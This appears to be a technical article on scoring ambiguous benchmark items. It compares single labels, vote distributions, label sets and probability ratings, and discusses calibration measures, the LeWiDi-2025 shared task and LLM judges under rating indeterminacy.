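The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 31 percent of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 66 percent for unambiguous ones. A model that wrote only one query per question, and got it right 66 percent of the time, would find 33 percent of the queries for questions with two readings. The 31 percent score is therefore about what a model would get if it almost never wrote a query for a second reading. Saparina and Lapata also report that models often captured only one interpretation. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

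In other situations, finding out which reading the person meant is more useful than listing the readings. *Illusion of Alignment* includes a test of exposing misunderstandings that comes close to measuring this skill, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below 50 percent on it.

### Answer, list the readings or ask

Whether an ambiguous item belongs in a test depends on what a competent person would do with it. If that person would simply answer, as with the pen and coffee question, the item can stay in an ordinary test with one correct answer, because resolving the ambiguity is part of the task. Programmers, for example, often settle an unclear request by looking at how the surrounding code handles similar cases.

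A competent person could list both readings of the gym question, and a database analyst can run both queries in seconds and label the results. A test should give full marks only to replies that include both answers. A benchmark that stores just one would mark half of a complete reply wrong or reward an incomplete one.

Making the "copy" setting work and phasing it out require different code, so a competent developer would probably ask the project's maintainers, who know which they want. The test gives the model no one to ask, so even a perfect developer would have to guess. OpenAI points out that people wrote these problem reports for human collaboration, often with long exchanges before anyone agreed on a fix. The benchmark gives the model the reports without those exchanges.

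The choice also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The same analyst might answer a casual question about gyms without comment, but ask before running a query that deletes records. For some items, such as the baby's socks, asking would not help if the photo were all anyone had, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

The cleaned benchmarks record some of the information needed to sort their items in this way.

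| Benchmark or audit | What the reviewers recorded |
|---|---|
| Platinum benchmarks | A single count of "bad" questions for each test, covering contradictions, ambiguities and other flaws |
| MMLU-Redux | The type of error in each question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Separate severity ratings for the description and the tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro audit | The type of fault, after checking whether nearby code resolves the ambiguity |
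| HLE-Verified | The type of fault, or the source of uncertainty and the kind of expert needed |

The SWE-Bench Pro audit comes closest to recording what a person would do, because it separates missing requirements from ambiguity that a programmer could resolve alone. The other labels mostly describe what is wrong with an item. HLE-Verified, for example, puts ambiguous, contradictory and underspecified questions in one category, though a competent person might list the readings of an ambiguous question and would point out the error in a contradictory one.

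Some of the uncertain questions in HLE-Verified have several interpretations, while others may have one right answer that the reviewers lacked the expertise to confirm. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged only about a third of those in physics, engineering and the humanities to be clearly valid as written, compared with over 90 percent of those in mathematics. They marked most of the rest as uncertain, not wrong. Dropping every uncertain question would therefore shift the test towards mathematics.

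SWE-bench Verified is the best starting point for testing whether models ask clarifying questions, because OpenAI released the ratings for all the tasks its developers reviewed. At least one developer considered the descriptions of about 650 of those tasks seriously underspecified. A researcher could give these tasks to a model, along with a simulated maintainer who knows the original fix and answers questions about it. The tasks would have to be new to the model, because a model that remembers the fix doesn't need to ask.

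## The same answers scored against four kinds of gold standard

A model's answer to an ambiguous item can be right on one benchmark and wrong on another, because benchmarks store different things as the correct answer. Most store one label, but others store the share of people who chose each label, the set of labels that the item's possible readings support, or the probability that the hypothesis is true.

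| Gold standard | What a perfect model must do | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | Pick the label that most annotators chose | Other readings, and how close the vote was |
| Label distribution | Give each label its share of the votes, including votes cast by mistake | Why people chose each label |
| Label set | List every label that a plausible reading supports, and no others | How many people favour each reading |
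| Probability | Match the average rating of how likely the hypothesis is | Whether the raters agreed |

### Uncertain NLI: a probability instead of a label

In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) argued that three labels are too coarse because some entailments are more certain than others. To build UNLI, they had crowdworkers use a slider to rate how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise. Each worker saw five SNLI pairs at a time and could adjust each rating in light of the other four. The slider was finest near 0 and 100 percent, because people are more sensitive to the difference between 0 and 1 percent than between 50 and 51. Two or three workers rated each of 61,597 pairs, and the average of their ratings became the gold standard.

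The gain is clearest for neutral pairs. SNLI gives the same label to all five of these hypotheses about the premise "A man is singing into a microphone".

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song | 95% |
| He is performing on stage | 84% |
| The song is special and meaningful | 15% |
| He is performing in a bar | 14% |
| He is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

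A probability works less well for a sentence with two readings. The hypothesis in AmbiEnt's wedding pair is true on one reading and false on the other, so if raters split evenly between 1 and 0, their average would be 0.5.

Meissner and colleagues ran into this limit when they converted UNLI ratings into label distributions for training. Their formula for a rating p was:

- below 0.5: entailment 0, neutral 2p, contradiction 1 − 2p
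- from 0.5 up: entailment 2p − 1, neutral 2 − 2p, contradiction 0

The formula converts a rating of 0.5 to 100 percent neutral, the only label that neither reading of the wedding pair supports. No rating lets it assign probability to both entailment and contradiction. It also gives the national anthem hypothesis a 99 percent probability of contradiction, though the hypothesis is merely unlikely.

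Chen and colleagues scored models by correlation with the gold ratings and by mean squared error. Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the ratings, so a model that halved every correct probability would still have a perfect correlation, but squared error would penalise it.

BERT did slightly worse than people on correlation but slightly better on squared error. On the development set, the average of three new human ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the gold ratings and a squared error of 0.076, while the best BERT model scored 0.68 and 0.069. The square roots of these errors show that people were typically off by about 28 percentage points and BERT by about 26. Bowman and Dahl had warned that a model can outscore people by learning what annotators usually say, and this is also possible when the gold ratings are averages.

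Nighojkar and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues never explain where the scale's labels, such as "impossible" and "very likely", came from.

### One pair and three models

An AmbiEnt pair shows how the same answers score under the four standards. The premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is "John and Anna are not a couple". The hypothesis is false if the premise means they are married to each other, but may be true if it means only that each of them is married. Five of nine crowdworkers chose neutral and four chose contradiction, and the experts' label set is {N, C}.

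Suppose model A gives neutral a probability of 0.95 and contradiction 0.05. Model B gives them 0.55 and 0.45, and model C gives them 0.05 and 0.95.

| Gold standard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label: neutral | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Distribution: 56% neutral, 44% contradiction | 0.39 away | 0.01 away | 0.51 away |
| Label set: {N, C} | {N}, wrong | {N, C}, right | {C}, wrong |
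| Probability: 0.25 | 0.40, too high | 0.24, very close | 0.04, too low |

Each distance in the second row is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. For model A, that is (0.39 + 0.39) / 2. In the third row, a label counts as part of the model's answer if the model assigns it a probability of at least 0.2.

Nobody collected slider ratings for this pair, so the last row uses a rough substitute. In UNLI's training data, the average rating is 0.425 for pairs labeled neutral in SNLI and 0.021 for pairs labeled contradiction. Weighting these averages by the nine votes gives a target of 0.25. Weighting them by each model's label probabilities gives 0.40 for model A, 0.24 for model B and 0.04 for model C.

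A and B have the same accuracy, although A nearly rules out a reading that four people chose. Against the label set, A and C score the same because each misses one reading. Against the distribution, A scores slightly better than C, but only because neutral had one more vote.

If one worker had switched from neutral to contradiction, the gold label would have changed to contradiction, making model C right and models A and B wrong. B would still be the closest to the votes, at a distance of 0.11, and the label set would be the same.

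B's good scores do not prove that it found both readings, because uncertainty about the label under a single reading could produce the same answers. Group exact match, which also tests B on the experts' rewrites, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Turning votes into label sets

A cut-off can also turn human votes into a label set, as in the 20 percent rule that Jiang and de Marneffe used. The table applies such a cut-off to seven examples that Liu and colleagues printed with nine votes each. The one example not yet described has the premise that it is "difficult to believe" that a masterpiece's author could have been only 23, and the hypothesis that the author was 23. The premise can express amazement or doubt.

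| Pair | Votes | Experts' set | Cut-offs that give this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat and the car | 7 N, 2 C | {N, C} | Up to 22% |
| More interesting seminars | 7 E, 2 N | {E, N} | Up to 22% |
| The 23-year-old author | 3 E, 6 N | {E, N} | Up to 33% |
| John and Anna | 5 N, 4 C | {N, C} | Up to 44% |
| The banned novel | 4 N, 5 C | {N, C} | Up to 44% |
| The December wedding | 3 E, 2 N, 4 C | {E, C} | Between 22% and 33% |
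| Half of all Americans | 1 E, 2 N, 6 C | {E, C} | None |

A cut-off of 20 percent recovers five of the seven sets. Raising it to 25 percent corrects the wedding pair but wrongly drops the second label from the cat and seminar pairs, where only two people chose it.

No cut-off works for the last pair, where "half" can mean about half or exactly half. Neutral got more votes than entailment, so any cut-off low enough to include entailment also includes neutral.

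Scoring against the vote shares does not solve this problem. A model that split its probability evenly between entailment and contradiction, one label for each reading, would be 0.39 from the vote shares. A model that missed the looser reading and put all its probability on contradiction would be closer, at 0.33.

Results for models are just as sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 5 percent to find pairs likely to be ambiguous. At that threshold, models A, B and C would all get {N, C} for the John and Anna example.

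### Calibration when people disagree

Researchers often check whether a model's confidence is justified. A calibrated model is right on 90 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90 percent. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

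Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this measure penalises a model for reproducing human disagreement. Suppose every pair in a test were like John and Anna, with neutral as the gold label. Models A and B would both be right every time. A's confidence of 95 percent would give it an error of 0.05, while B's 55 percent would give it an error of 0.45, even though B is much closer to the votes.

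Baan and colleagues found the same effect on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared RoBERTa with a hypothetical model whose probabilities exactly matched each label's share of the hundred votes. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant and here made its probabilities less extreme.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Copy of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
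| Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only a little closer to the votes. It reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions.

To set a realistic target for models, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of each pair's hundred votes and treated each label's share of them as a model's prediction. Both versions of RoBERTa had far more large errors than these samples did. On a pair whose votes split 60 to 40, a sample of 20 would be off by only about 0.08 per label on average.

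Their title slightly overstates the case, because ECE still has a legitimate use. If 60 percent of people would choose neutral, a panel of a hundred will have a neutral majority about 97 percent of the time. A model should therefore give neutral a probability of 97 percent when predicting the panel's majority and 60 percent when predicting its vote shares, and it is a mistake to use one probability for both.

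*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects ECE for similar reasons and instead uses KL divergence, which takes every label's probability into account. It also separates items people disagree on from items they agree on.

### Choosing a measure of distance

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, wanted a score as easy to read as ordinary accuracy. For each label, their "soft accuracy" takes the share of annotators who chose it or the model's probability for it, whichever is smaller. It adds these up for each item and averages the sums over all items. The score equals 1 minus the distance used above. For John and Anna, model A gets 61 percent, B gets 99 and C gets 49.

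Soft accuracy is provably never higher than a common score, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence score can overstate how closely a model matches people's judgments. If people split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20 and 80 percent, its soft accuracy is 70 percent but its divergence score is 93 percent. Model C, which nearly ignores the majority's reading of John and Anna, would get a divergence score of 75 percent.

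Kurniawan and colleagues also generated random votes and predictions to see which measures are correlated. Soft accuracy and the divergence score had a correlation above 0.9, while soft and ordinary accuracy were often only weakly related. Real models' predictions are not random, so soft and ordinary accuracy may be more closely related in practice than this result suggests.

Another tested measure, entropy correlation, shows only whether a model is more uncertain on items that people disagree about more. On the John and Anna item, a model that gave 56% to entailment and 44% to contradiction would match the entropy of the human labels exactly but have one label wrong.

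The choice of measure can change the conclusion about a single model. Meissner and colleagues grouped the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI by entropy and tested a BERT model trained on vote shares. Its accuracy fell from 67 percent on the pairs with the lowest entropy to 51 percent on those with the highest, but its Jensen-Shannon distance barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27. They conclude that the model detects ambiguous pairs and adjusts its probabilities.

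A steady distance is weak evidence for that, because a model can stay nearly the same distance from unanimous and split votes without adjusting its probabilities. For example, a model that always gave the three labels probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent would be 0.34 from a unanimous vote for its first choice and 0.31 from an even three-way split.

### A shared task on predicting disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data. Fifteen teams entered. The task covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and NLI. The NLI data were the 500 pairs from VariErr, with the labels four annotators gave in the first round.

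Teams could predict the share of annotators who chose each label, the labels each annotator chose, or both. For the pair "yeah i can believe that" and "I agree with what you said", two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the correct shares were 50, 50 and 0 percent. Annotators could choose several labels, so the organisers treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

The table converts the published distances into the average error in a label's share. The last column gives the percentage of yes-or-no predictions about individual annotators that were wrong.

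| System | Method | Error in shares (points) | Wrong about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| twinhter | BERT trained on each annotator's view separately | 12 | 12.4% |
| Uncertain Mis(Takes) | Groups 128 machine-written explanations by meaning | 15 | Did not enter |
| BoN Appetit | Combines repeated answers from a language model | 18 | 27.2% |
| DeMeVa | Shows a language model ten examples per annotator | 19 | 22.8% |
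| Opt-ICL | Fine-tunes a language model and shows it past labels | 22 | 27.0% |
| McMaster | RoBERTa with annotators' demographic details | 32 | 34.3% |
| Baseline | Always gives the most frequent answer | 30 | 34.5% |

Opt-ICL won the competition overall, but the much smaller BERT system did best on NLI. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, twinhter, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa all used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation such as "the premise does not say" practically reveals the label. If the systems also saw explanations for the test items, their scores are weak evidence of how well they can predict disagreement from the sentences alone.

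The BoN Appetit team found that averaging or voting over repeated answers helped, but picking the best of several answers, which works in mathematics, did not. This makes sense when the target is a spread of opinions, because no single answer is best.

The gold standard also includes mistakes, because the competition used only VariErr's first round. To score perfectly, a system would have to predict labels that the annotators abandoned in the second round.

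### Forced choices and automatic judges

Vote shares have another weakness if annotators may choose only one label. For John and Anna, let a be the share of people who accept only neutral and b the share who accept both labels. If a fraction f of the second group picks neutral when forced to choose, then:

share of neutral votes = a + f · b

The observed five-ninths vote for neutral could come from a group in which five people see only the neutral reading and four see only the other. It fits equally well if all nine accept both readings and five happen to prefer neutral. AmbiEnt's crowdworkers usually accepted all the readings once they saw them, so votes on its ambiguous items may largely reflect which acceptable reading people prefer.

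*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. Forced choices can't show which sets of answers raters accept unless every possible set has its own option. A yes-or-no question needs a third option, such as "maybe", that raters are told to use when both answers are reasonable. By the same logic, an NLI task would need seven options, one for each non-empty combination of the three labels.

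Guerdan and colleagues studied language models that judge the output of other AI systems. Developers usually choose a judge by comparing its ratings with those of people who had to pick a single option. This method can favour the wrong judge if people and models choose differently when more than one option seems right.

Suppose people consider ten comments toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and call them harmless when they have to choose. A judge that recognizes both readings but answers "toxic" when it must choose one would agree with people on none of the ten. A judge that misses the toxic reading would agree on all ten. If everyone could give both answers, the first judge would agree with people on all ten and the second on none.

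Guerdan and colleagues scored eight judge models on a real toxicity task. Mistral Small ranked first when they scored against sets of acceptable ratings, but seventh when they scored against forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices, yet it was 30 percent worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions about which comments were toxic.

One argument for letting raters select a set of answers is that it leaves the decision about ambiguous cases to whoever uses the ratings. A moderator might remove any comment with a toxic reading, while someone else might want only the clear cases. The argument depends on raters choosing carefully, and they may select too many answers when allowed several. AmbiEnt's workers accepted nearly half of the distractors, though some of those were fair paraphrases.

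### How many votes, and whose?

The precision of a label distribution depends on how many people voted. If three of five people choose neutral, the 95 percent range for the share in the wider population is about 23 to 88 percent. If 60 of 100 do, the range is about 50 to 69 percent. Collecting twenty times as many votes reduces the standard error only by a factor of about 4.5.

Because of this, even a model that predicts the true shares will have an average distance above zero. If 60 percent of people would choose neutral for a pair and the rest contradiction, such a model would on average be 0.17 away from a sample of five votes and 0.04 away from a sample of a hundred. For the John and Anna pair, which has nine votes, the estimated neutral share is between 27 and 81 percent. That range is narrow enough to reject models A and C, but model B's distance of 0.01 is partly luck.

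With few votes, a model can also score better by exaggerating its confidence. Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model scores best by reporting the probabilities it estimates. This holds if the benchmark contains the true shares, but not if it has only a handful of votes. Suppose 90 percent of people would choose neutral and the benchmark has five votes, which will all be neutral 59 percent of the time. A model that answers 90 percent will be 0.12 away from the vote share on average, while one that answers 100 percent will be only 0.10 away. The shared task, with four annotators, rewards exaggeration in the same way. Using squared differences would remove this advantage, and collecting a hundred votes would nearly remove it.

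More votes do not make the annotators more representative. ChaosNLI's vote shares come from crowdworkers who passed a screening test, and the shared task's come from four people with training in computational linguistics. The same four people labeled its training and test data, so a system can score well by learning their habits. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the shared task did not test predictions for new annotators.

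### When a label set rewards hedging

Scoring against label sets doesn't require counting votes, but some scoring methods reward a model for listing extra labels. For John and Anna, model A's answer {N} has perfect precision but includes only one of the two correct labels, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that listed all three labels would get 0.80, even though one is wrong. Both answers score zero under exact match.

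A benchmark that accepts any label in the set, by contrast, is too lenient. Models A and C would both get full marks on the John and Anna example without identifying the second reading, and a random guess would be correct two times in three.

A set of labels can also reflect uncertainty about which one is correct. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models with conformal prediction, which produces a set large enough to include the correct label at a chosen rate. A model's set may contain neutral and contradiction because either could be correct, while AmbiEnt's {N, C} means that both are. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's, although two models matched the human majority on over 90 percent of the text pairs. Most of those pairs were neutral, so always answering "neutral" could have scored about 85 percent.
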